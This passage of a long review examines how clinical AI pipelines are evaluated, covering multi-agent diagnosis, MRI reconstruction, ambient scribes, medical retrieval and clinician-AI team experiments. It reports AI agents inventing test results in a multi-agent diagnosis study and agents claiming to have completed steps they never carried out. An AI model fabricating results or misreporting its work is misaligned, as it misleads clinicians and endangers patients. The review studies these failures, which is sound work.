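The best-of-breed system invented test results in 165 cases (13.9%), while the top system did so in 5 (0.4%). Of the 174 cases that only the top system got right, 81 involved an invented result and another 63 involved insufficient information gathering.

Missing data cannot explain all of the inventions, though. The researchers recorded insufficient data gathering in only 84 of the best-of-breed system's cases, so at least 81 of the 165 inventions happened without a recorded shortage. The model's change of role may have contributed. When Gemini-2.0-Flash worked alone during selection, it could order a missing scan and receive the real report. The interface in the best-of-breed system removed that option, and the selection score did not measure how the model would behave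 without it.

### What caused the loss

Bedi and colleagues attribute the failure largely to poor compatibility between different models. Their results for all 34 systems can be used to check this explanation, because some of the systems differ from the best-of-breed system in only one component.

| Gathers | Interprets | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 67.7% (best-of-breed) |
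| Llama-3.3-70b | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 72.8% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70b | 71.8% |

Replacing the gatherer recovered at least 5 points, while replacing the diagnoser recovered 3 to 4, so the gatherer, GPT-4o, seems to have been the larger problem. All seven multi-agent systems with GPT-4o as the gatherer scored between 67% and 72%, while the three with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the gatherer scored between 75.9% and 77.4%.

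The researchers chose GPT-4o as the gatherer because their gathering metric divides coverage by the number of requests, which favors models that order few tests. In the final test, GPT-4o covered 0.46 of the recommended categories with 3.6 requests per patient, a ratio of 0.13. The top system's gatherer was more thorough but had a lower ratio, 0.11, because it covered 0.71 with 6.5 requests. Coverage of 0.46 would also have disqualified GPT-4o under the researchers' rule, but they had measured 0.64 when it was doing all three tasks.

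A different metric might have predicted accuracy better. Coverage alone has a rank correlation of about 0.53 with accuracy across the 34 systems, calculated from the published results, although the system made up entirely of DeepSeek-R1 covered 0.76 of the categories and had the lowest accuracy, 54%. The figure of −0.057 is therefore evidence against this particular ratio, but it does not show that gathering cannot be scored usefully. Still, a careful developer might choose this kind of ratio, and the researchers could not have known from the component scores that it would be misleading.

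The diagnosis score also mixed skill at diagnosis with skill at gathering data, because it came from runs in which each model gathered its own. When Gemini-2.0-Flash gathered and interpreted the data for both models, GPT-4o diagnosed 77.4% of patients correctly and Gemini-2.0-Flash 75.9%, the reverse of their order during selection. The difference is only 18 cases, but Gemini-2.0-Flash may not have been the best model at diagnosis. A score for diagnosis alone would probably not have fixed the system, because GPT-4o in all three roles reached only 71.0%.

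These figures make the result less paradoxical, because they suggest that it came more from choosing the wrong components based on reasonable-looking scores than from excellent components failing to work together. A hospital that has only the scores would face the same outcome either way.

The evidence for incompatibility is weaker than it first appears. Three-model systems had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for single-model systems (excluding the DeepSeek-R1 system) and 74.8% for two-model systems. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o was also the gatherer in four of the six three-model systems but only two of the twelve two-model systems, so the comparison partly reflects GPT-4o's performance as a gatherer.

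### Other objections

The researchers identified the top rival by its score on the test cases, which favours a system that was lucky on them. This bias does not affect the comparison with the best single agent, Gemini-2.0-Flash, because it already had the highest diagnostic accuracy on the selection cases. A developer choosing by end-to-end accuracy would have picked it before the test. It beat the best-of-breed system by 8.0 points, with a confidence interval of 5.4 to 10.6.

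The researchers also tested only one best-of-breed system. McNemar's test accounts for chance differences among patients and cannot be used to predict how a system built from other models, chosen by other metrics, would perform. The researchers came closest to repeating the experiment when they assembled five other three-model systems from the next-best models for each task. These systems scored between 67.4% and 73.2%, all below the best single agent, but they share components with the best-of-breed system and with each other.

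Another limitation, which Bedi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the orchestration (the program that routes work between agents) was basic. If the diagnosing agent had been able to send requests back to the gatherer, some of the 165 forbidden orders might have produced real results. The top system used the same orchestration and rarely needed to send requests back, so the weakness did not by itself prevent a system from performing well. Better orchestration might shrink the gap, but nobody has rerun these 34 systems with it.

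All the data came from one hospital and covered four conditions, a limitation the study addresses only by calling for external validation. The range of cases was narrow enough that o3-mini, working alone, got 63.5% right while requesting about three tests per hundred patients, effectively diagnosing from the history. The best-of-breed system was only 4 percentage points more accurate.

### Experiments in which component choice worked

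A later experiment separates evidence gathering from diagnosis more cleanly. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each model started from a one-sentence referral, questioned a simulated patient, requested tests and committed to a diagnosis. It also diagnosed the same cases with all the evidence supplied at once, which gives a component score for diagnosis that does not depend on the model's own questions. A diagnosis counted as a success if it at least identified the right type of disease.

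GLM 5.3 Flash did best in its own consultations. The researchers removed its diagnoses from the transcripts and had the other six models diagnose from the information it had gathered.

| Model | Given the full case | After its own consultation | After GLM's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
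| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

GPT-6 Luna had the best diagnosis score, and pairing it with the model that was best at gathering evidence gave the highest accuracy (56.3%) of any combination that had to gather its own evidence. The pair scored 8.9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Luna alone. It also scored higher than GLM 5.3 Flash alone (54.4%), but that difference was not statistically significant, so the cautious reading is that pairing the best model for each task did not reduce accuracy.

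With GLM 5.3 Flash as the gatherer, the seven models ranked in exactly the same order as on full cases, so the full-case scores would have identified the best diagnoser, GPT-6 Luna. But they greatly overstated its accuracy, which fell from 83.9% on full cases to 56.3% with the gatherer. The gap between the best and worst models also shrank from 29 points to 11.

Several differences from the abdominal study could explain the better outcome. The researchers chose GLM 5.3 Flash for its results across complete consultations rather than for ordering few tests, and it requested more investigations than any other model. They measured diagnosis on fixed evidence. They also presented each transcript as though the receiving model had conducted the consultation itself, which removed much of the unfamiliarity of receiving another model's transcript. No experiment has yet varied these differences one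 at a time.

Outside medicine, *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* describes a system that had to find one entry in a table of 200 and then solve the small arithmetic problem in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but made arithmetic mistakes, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arithmetic perfectly but sometimes extracted the wrong entry. When each model did the step it was better at, the system was right every time. The task suits this method unusually well because the extracted problem contains everything the second model needs. Across several other systems, choosing a model for each component improved accuracy by 5% to 70% over using one model throughout. The selection method evaluated each component from its inputs and outputs inside the running system, and could also take the final result into account.

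### Teams of agents and single agents

Mixing models may help more when they examine the same evidence together than when they work in a chain. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that each received the complete case and took turns proposing and criticising diagnoses. A supervising model then decided the final list. On a set of rare-disease cases, a team of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranked the correct disease first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best team of identical models and 37.6% for the best single model.

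The advantage is plausible, because an agent in a discussion can correct a mistake that would pass down a chain, and different models are less likely to make the same mistake. But the advantage is small. On a second set, which had 165 complex case reports, the mixed team scored 36.4% and the best uniform team 35.8%, a difference of one case. Some teams of identical models did worse than the same model working alone, and a mixed team could still abandon a correct answer when two agents agreed on a wrong one.

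Whether several agents beat one depends heavily on the task. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave systems batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. As the batch grew from 5 tasks to 80, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6% for a single agent and from 90.6% to 65.3% for a system that assigned each task to its own agent. By contrast, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) found that none of 14 multi-agent and ensemble designs beat a single pass by one model at removing identifying details from clinical text.

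Many reported gains are hard to interpret because a multi-agent system usually does more computation than the single model it is compared with. *AI Consilium* (2026) criticizes medical studies for this and calls for controls with matched computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave both designs the same amount of computation on non-medical questions that require several reasoning steps, and single agents did as well or better. In the abdominal study, multi-agent systems won only 52.9% of the accuracy comparisons with single agents.

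A system's design can matter more than which models it uses. *AD-CARE* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease that follows clinical guidelines. When it was run with each of eight language models, its accuracy stayed between 78.7% and 80.4%, although the cost of running it ranged from $2.77 to $70.32. The effects of instructions and design can also depend on each other. In *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (2025), detailed guideline-based instructions brought no gain to single models, so a developer who tested them only that way would have had no reason to keep them. But with those instructions, every model did better as a team of specialist agents than alone, while with simpler instructions only the largest model did.

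### Whether the effect persists in newer models

There appears to be no direct replication of the abdominal study with 2026 models, so nobody knows whether a best-of-breed system chosen the same way would still lose by 10 points. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) is a larger benchmark, with 10,000 cases covering 19 conditions. Larger models diagnose 82% to 88% of its cases correctly while requesting their own tests. However, the benchmark draws on the same hospital database, and these results do not compare systems built from separately chosen components.

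Invented results may be less of a problem than they were. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that agents still sometimes reported completing steps they had never carried out, but this happened mostly with agents built on two weaker models. The stronger agents' remaining mistakes were skipping confirmations and failing to check what a tool had returned. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases and rarely found invented information in their reasoning. Neither study tested a model that received its information from an unfamiliar gatherer, which is the arrangement in which the best-of-breed system failed.

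Models still gather information poorly. In the blood-cancer cases, they obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. The share of information a model obtained correlated with its overall accuracy at 0.69, compared with −0.057 in the abdominal study. This measure does not penalize ordering more tests, although part of the correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both gathering and diagnosis. *ClinVerse* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated consultations, where stronger models collected more information and reached more consistent diagnoses.

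A developer who relies on a good diagnosis score can therefore still choose the wrong system. Of the seven models Ravenda and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing a complete case, but when it had to conduct the consultation itself, it came third, 7 points behind GLM 5.3 Flash.

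## Tests of imaging, speech and retrieval pipelines

Many clinical pipelines run in a fixed order without agents. Each produces an intermediate output, such as a reconstructed image, a transcript or a set of retrieved passages. Evaluators can score this output and the final one from the same run, then check whether the two scores are correlated. In the studies below, intermediate scores were usually enough to identify large failures, but they were less reliable for choosing between systems with similar scores or finding small errors that matter to a patient.

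### From raw MRI signal to a tissue measurement

An MRI scanner builds an image from measurements of many spatial frequencies. It makes these measurements one after another, and a complete examination can take up to an hour. To save time, the scanner can skip most of them, and a reconstruction model estimates the image from the rest. A segmentation model then outlines each tissue.

One type of knee scan produces two images with different contrast, and software uses the ratio between them to calculate T2 at every point. T2 measures, in milliseconds, how quickly the signal fades, and it changes as the collagen in cartilage degenerates. The final output is the average T2 of each tissue, typically 30 to 40 ms for cartilage and 10 to 15 ms for the meniscus, the pad between the thigh and shin bones.

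*SKM-TEA* (Desai, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) provides scans of 155 Stanford patients for testing this pipeline. The dataset includes the raw signal, reference images, hand-drawn tissue outlines and boxes around 16 kinds of abnormality. Desai later said that such workflow-based benchmarks should contain data from each stage, so that developers can test the stages separately and together, and should measure something users care about, in this case T2.

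The published baseline tests used models for one stage at a time. In the reconstruction test, models rebuilt images from about a sixth or an eighth of the raw signal, and T2 was calculated within the hand-drawn outlines. In the segmentation test, models outlined tissues on the scanner's own images. These tests show how much T2 error each stage causes, but not how the errors combine when both stages use models.

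The usual score for segmentation is Dice, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps an expert's:

Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (model's area + expert's area)

A Dice score of 1 means that the outlines are identical. For every tissue, the correlation between Dice and T2 error had a magnitude of at most 0.4. The researchers assessed reconstruction with PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) and SSIM (structural similarity), two standard measures of how closely an image matches its reference. Both measures had correlations with T2 error of at most 0.52. The paper calls these correlations very weak, which is harsh for 0.52, though even that correlation accounts for only about 27% of the variation in T2 error.

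A model can have a higher Dice score than another but measure T2 less accurately. Suppose a region of cartilage covers 1,000 pixels, all with a T2 of 35 ms. One model misses 100 of them, so its Dice score is 0.947, but its average T2 is still exactly right. Another model finds all 1,000 but adds 100 pixels bordering the joint fluid, where T2 is 90 ms. Its Dice score is slightly better, at 0.952, but its average T2 is 40 ms, 5 ms too high.

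Two of the reconstruction methods show a similar divergence in real scans. One used a separate model for each of the two images, while the other used a single model to rebuild both together. These are their results with a sixth of the signal:

| | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, first / second image | 35.0 / 34.5 dB | 35.0 / 34.2 dB |
| SSIM, first / second image | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
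| T2 error, kneecap cartilage | 0.56 ms | 1.69 ms |
| T2 error, meniscus | 2.48 ms | 1.31 ms |

The image scores are almost equal, but the joint model's error is three times as large for kneecap cartilage and about half as large for the meniscus. Desai and colleagues suggest that the joint model favoured the first image, where cartilage gives a stronger signal, which made the ratio between the images less reliable. With only an eighth of the signal, the joint model's PSNR fell, but its T2 error for kneecap cartilage improved to 0.59 ms. The researchers think blurring may have averaged out some of the noise.

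Larger differences were easier to predict. Segmentation models that used only the second, lower-contrast image had the lowest Dice scores and the largest T2 errors in all four tissues. Reconstruction models that incorporated the scanner's physics had better PSNR and SSIM than general-purpose ones. They also had smaller T2 errors in kneecap cartilage, but not consistently in the meniscus.

The dataset also illustrates an interface problem. Scanner software corrects geometric distortion in its finished images, so outlines drawn on those images do not fit images rebuilt from the raw signal. The dataset therefore includes a second, adjusted set of outlines. A developer who used the wrong set would measure T2 in the wrong place, even if both models had excellent scores.

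All the scans came from one hospital and one manufacturer's scanners. T2 is also an intermediate measurement, not a diagnosis, and the baseline tests do not show how large an error would change a patient's treatment.

### Whether a lesion survives reconstruction

Researchers can test diagnosis more directly by checking whether an abnormality is still visible after reconstruction. PSNR is poorly suited to this because it averages the error over the whole image. Mai, Pham and colleagues calculated in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) that erasing a small stroke of 100 mm³ would change PSNR by about 0.03 dB, whereas PSNR typically varied by more than 1 dB between patients in the knee scans. PSNR can therefore miss an erased lesion, though the calculation doesn't show how often reconstruction models erase one.

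In a simulation, *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) found that a reconstruction network greatly improved the appearance of brain images, but a small lesion disappeared when the scan was accelerated fourfold or more. *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added two checks to the usual image scores. The first measured similarity inside the boxes radiologists had drawn around abnormalities, and the second tested whether reconstruction changed the predictions of a program that detects abnormalities. The second check is closer to diagnosis, but an unchanged prediction can still be wrong.

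Few studies compare image scores with radiologists' judgments. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both for the same data. The true number could be higher, because they worked largely from titles and abstracts. Radiologists' judgments are also an imperfect standard. In a 2020 reconstruction challenge, radiologists' agreement with one another was only 0.457 and 0.386, where 1 is complete agreement.

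Image scores can still help find obvious failures. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025) tested a reconstruction product whose images mostly had SSIM scores above 0.90. The few that scored poorly were the ones in which readers had noticed artifacts. A low score was therefore a good reason to inspect an image, though a lesion could still be missing from one that scored well.

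### Transcripts and finished notes

In an AI scribe, the intermediate output is the transcript. Tests of commercial scribes only partly support the claim by Jaiswal and colleagues that transcript quality "effectively determines note quality".

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five scribes. Four of the scribes produced transcripts, and the researchers counted the transcript errors that could affect a note. They then checked each note against a list of important clinical facts.

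| Scribe | Transcript errors per consultation | Share of those errors that reached the note | Facts missing or wrong in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| B | 6.3 | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| C | 20.9 | 15.6% | 22.1% |
| D | 22.1 | 25.7% | 23.3% |

Scribe C made more than three times as many transcript errors as scribe B, but their notes were about equally accurate. Across the four scribes, notes had roughly 13 missing or wrong facts per consultation, but only about three transcript errors reached the note, so most note errors probably arose during drafting. About three quarters of note errors were omissions, which a better speech recogniser would not fix if the transcript already contained the information.

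Anderson and colleagues placed the phone about a foot from the speaker in a quiet room, so transcripts may matter more in ordinary clinics than in their test. Their comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the transcript, because the scribes have different drafting models.

Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of noise by adding it to 272 simulated consultations and keeping the drafting model the same. Steady noise that barely changed the word error rate nearly doubled the share of unsafe outputs, to 27.2%. Slightly louder noise raised the word error rate from 17.3% to 18.0%, but the share of unsafe outputs fell to 25.7%. Loud background conversation raised the word error rate to 54.7% and made about nine in ten outputs unsafe. Word error rate therefore identified the worst recordings but not the smaller changes in safety. A language model graded the outputs using facts that physicians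 had checked, so the percentages of unsafe outputs depend partly on its judgment.

Whether a transcript error reaches the note depends partly on whether the speakers repeat the information. Latif, Faisal and colleagues inserted errors into transcripts and found that repetition in the conversation allowed recovery from 38.6% of them (*Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, 2026). Reversed negations and confusions between similar-sounding medical terms were more likely to reach the note when the speakers had not repeated the information.

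*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a dangerous speech recognition error with a low word error rate. A doctor asks a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips are swelling or their throat is closing, which are possible signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The patient answers "Not throat" and says they can feel something in their lips. The speech recogniser writes "not so", which loses the denial of throat symptoms. The word error rate for the reply was 12%, but clinicians rated the error's clinical impact as significant. In another conversation, the recogniser changed "been feeling fine actually" to "it's sitting fine actually". The word error rate was 33%, but clinicians saw no clinical impact.

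Across 278 patient replies, the rank correlation between word error rate and the clinicians' ratings was 0.21. The best of the 28 existing metrics reached an absolute correlation of 0.42. The researchers left out perfectly transcribed replies and added some with high error rates, so the correlation might differ in an ordinary sample. They also judged each reply on its own, whereas a drafting model might have corrected some of the errors using the rest of the conversation.

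Developers can try to improve the metric by counting only important words. In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) calculates an error rate from a fixed list of 19,373 terms for drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. This should give more weight to a wrong drug name, but it would not count a dropped "don't" unless the word belonged to a listed phrase. It could also miss an error reported in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, where "upper right canine" became "upper left canine".

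A perfect transcript can still contain false information if the speech it records was wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes, 10 when interpreting patients and 10 when interpreting clinicians. The first scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into the note, 8 from patients' speech and 3 from clinicians'. The second carried over 12, 10 from patients' speech and 2 from clinicians'. A word error rate measured against the interpreter's words would not count any of these as errors.

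Scores for finished notes also depend on how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues, who found a verified failure in nearly a third of notes, started with 13,678 possible errors. An importance filter reduced these to 5,898, and 618 remained after two AI models tried to refute them. Excluding invented identities and dates, for which a linked patient record would have supplied the correct details, lowered the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%. An insensitive final score can also make a transcript look better than it is. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) compared summaries written from automatic and human transcripts and found no significant difference on a measure of similarity in meaning, but a language model's ratings were on average 2 to 5 points lower for the automatic transcripts.

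### Retrieved passages and answers

Retrieval systems look up documents before answering a question. Software divides a collection of articles, guidelines or textbooks into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and gives them to a language model. The model then writes an answer, usually with citations so that a doctor can check the sources. The answer can include information that was not in the model's training data.

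*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) scored each stage separately. It listed the facts needed to answer each of 100 patient questions and 100 exam-style cases adequately. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts then checked whether the retrieved passages contained the listed facts, whether the model cited the right passages, and whether its answer was accurate and complete.

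Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and none were relevant for 31% of questions. A search about whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of this material in its answer. With retrieval, the share of factually accurate answers fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

Better retrieval was associated with better answers. When the system retrieved a necessary fact and GPT-4o cited the passage, GPT-4o included 66.8% of such facts in its answers, compared with 63.7% of the same facts without retrieval. When the system failed to retrieve the fact, GPT-4o's share fell from 58.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with it. Llama's share fell much further, from 46.7% to 39.4%, so failed searches made it omit facts that it had included without retrieval.

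The researchers then improved retrieval by rewriting the search queries and filtering out irrelevant passages. They tested the revised system on new questions, including 1,278 published clinical cases. The table shows the change in diagnostic accuracy compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Original retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 points | +5.0 points |
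| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 points | +3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 points | +2.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 points | −1.0 point |

Every model was more accurate with the improved retrieval than with the original, so in this case work on one component did improve the whole system. But GPT-5.4 was still slightly more accurate without any retrieval. A retrieval score may help a developer choose between two retrievers, but it cannot show whether the system needs one. To find that out, the developer has to run the language model alone on the same questions.

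Direct evidence linking retrieval scores to accuracy on new cases is limited. Experts examined retrieval in only 27 of the published cases, all answered by Llama-3.1-8B. The share of relevant passages among the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%. In a set of 45 cases, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with improved retrieval, 36.3% of the passages the model cited were irrelevant, so the citations for a correct answer did not necessarily support it.

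Retrieval might help strong models more when their training data lacks the necessary information, such as a hospital's own protocols, a recently changed guideline or a patient's records. Kim and colleagues note that benchmarks like theirs rarely include questions that require such information.

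## Experiments with clinicians and patients using the system

The tests described so far measure only the software's output. To study the human-AI team, researchers give people the same written cases or images with and without the software. In most of these experiments, doctors who use a program that outperforms them improve only part of the way to its level or not at all. In one from 2026, doctors did far better than the advice they received. Standalone performance therefore does not reliably predict the team's performance.

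### Physicians with GPT-4

In an early trial, physicians gained almost no benefit from using a language model that did very well on its own. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

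The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 8. When a researcher gave the cases to GPT-4 and submitted its answers unaltered, the median score was 92%.

The 92% is a score for written reasoning, not the share of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. It comes from three runs on six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompt in advance, while the physicians wrote their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists suggested reasons why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4, including that they wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, but notes that nobody tested these reasons in the trial.

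Later trials had better results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium*, and had no clear advantage over GPT-4 alone. In response to the 2024 result, *From Tool to Teammate* gave GPT-4 instructions for collaborating with a doctor. Physicians then diagnosed better than with conventional resources, whether GPT-4 gave the first opinion or the second. Again, physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

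### Members of the public

People without medical training also have to work out which symptoms to mention. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bean and others in which diagnostic accuracy was about 95% when language models were given the written cases directly, but only about a third when laypeople described the cases to them. Breda and colleagues attribute most of the drop to information that the users left out or misreported.

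In their own experiment, they tested a remedy by randomly assigning 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed them before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, judged by whether the top five suggestions included the diagnosis a clinician had given. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the chatbot used standard medical-history questions (77.5%) or chose its own (72.1%).

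The underlying model was the same throughout, so the interview produced the gain. But only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis to compare with. The experiment also scored the chatbot's list without testing what users would do after reading it.

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a description of a real patient's symptoms and asked whether the patient should seek emergency care, see a doctor or treat the problem at home. Participants answered, read advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and answered again.

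Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in earlier testing, so its users closed about two thirds of the gap between their initial accuracy and the app's. With ChatGPT, accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. The researchers had entered the full case description themselves and showed participants only the result, so missing information cannot explain the lack of improvement. In separate interviews with 24 people, some doubted ChatGPT's sources and some felt overwhelmed by too much information, but the researchers did not test either explanation in the trial.

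### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show where a team of physician and AI loses accuracy. The study used CORA, a program that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with citations. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and sources, and could then change their own answer.

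The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%). The following breakdown comes from the same counts.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
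| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Ignoring correct advice was the most harmful behaviour. In 61 decisions, a physician started with a wrong answer, saw the right one from CORA, and still finished wrong. In 17 others, a physician showed automation bias by giving up a right answer after CORA offered a wrong one. Physicians also rejected CORA's wrong advice 31 times, but this did not make up for the correct advice they ignored.

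The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. But in the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were wrong (the bottom row of the table), no physician changed to the right answer, which suggests that the second look didn't contribute.

Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought a citation supported it, whether or not the answer was right. When CORA was right and a physician's first answer was wrong, the physician adopted CORA's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, compared with 34.0% if none did. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they saw one. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations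 at random, so physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have been more easily persuaded that the source supported it.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

An average improvement can hide serious harm in the cases where the software is wrong. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment designed to expose such harm. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed 10 past intensive-care patients and rated how concerned they were about each. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. The researchers deliberately included cases in which the algorithm did well, moderately and badly.

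*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to the difference between participants' ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies without AI, so a 100% loss equals that difference.

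The algorithm had trouble with some patients whom participants assessed easily on their own, and its misleading predictions often changed participants' minds about them. Adding the explanatory notes did little to prevent this. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from a randomised study by Jabbour and others, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

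Nearly all of Morey and colleagues' participants were students, mostly undergraduates, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. The 96% to 120% loss applies to the worst predictions the researchers found among the selected cases, so a hospital would need to know how often such predictions occur among its own patients to estimate the average effect.

### Differences between radiologists

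The same software can help one radiologist and hinder another. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists, covering 324 patients and 15 possible findings. Radiologists estimated the probability of each finding on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without the AI's estimates, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from a reference probability.

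Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. With it, the most improved radiologist's error fell by 1.4 points and the worst affected radiologist's rose by 1.3. When the researchers divided the radiologists at the median and corrected for chance variation, one half improved by an average of 0.47 points and the other half got worse by 0.36. The average change for the whole group was therefore close to zero and didn't represent either half.

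Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without AI did not predict who would benefit from AI. Weaker readers appeared to benefit more when the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they measured each on a different set. The apparent relationship was a statistical artefact, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will probably do better on them the second time, even if the AI contributes nothing.

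The accuracy of the AI's estimate mattered more. When it was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors rose by 16.8 points. Mistakes that large affected only 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate group. The pattern was less clear when the researchers used AUROC, so these results do not show that every improvement in the AI's accuracy will help radiologists.

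### How better software can make a worse team

Suppose a hospital replaces a program that is right for 85% of patients with one that is right for 90%. Its doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, including in the cases the program gets wrong. The old program's mistakes look odd, so doctors who already have the right answer keep it 92% of the time when the program is wrong. The new program supports its mistakes with convincing citations, and doctors keep their right answers only 35% of the time. Chanda and colleagues observed roughly these two rates. With either program, doctors who are wrong accept correct advice 64% of the time, and doctors who are right never change their answer when the program agrees with them.

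| Per 1,000 patients | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Program and doctor both right | 680 | 720 |
| Doctor wrong, accepts correct advice | 109 of 170 | 115 of 180 |
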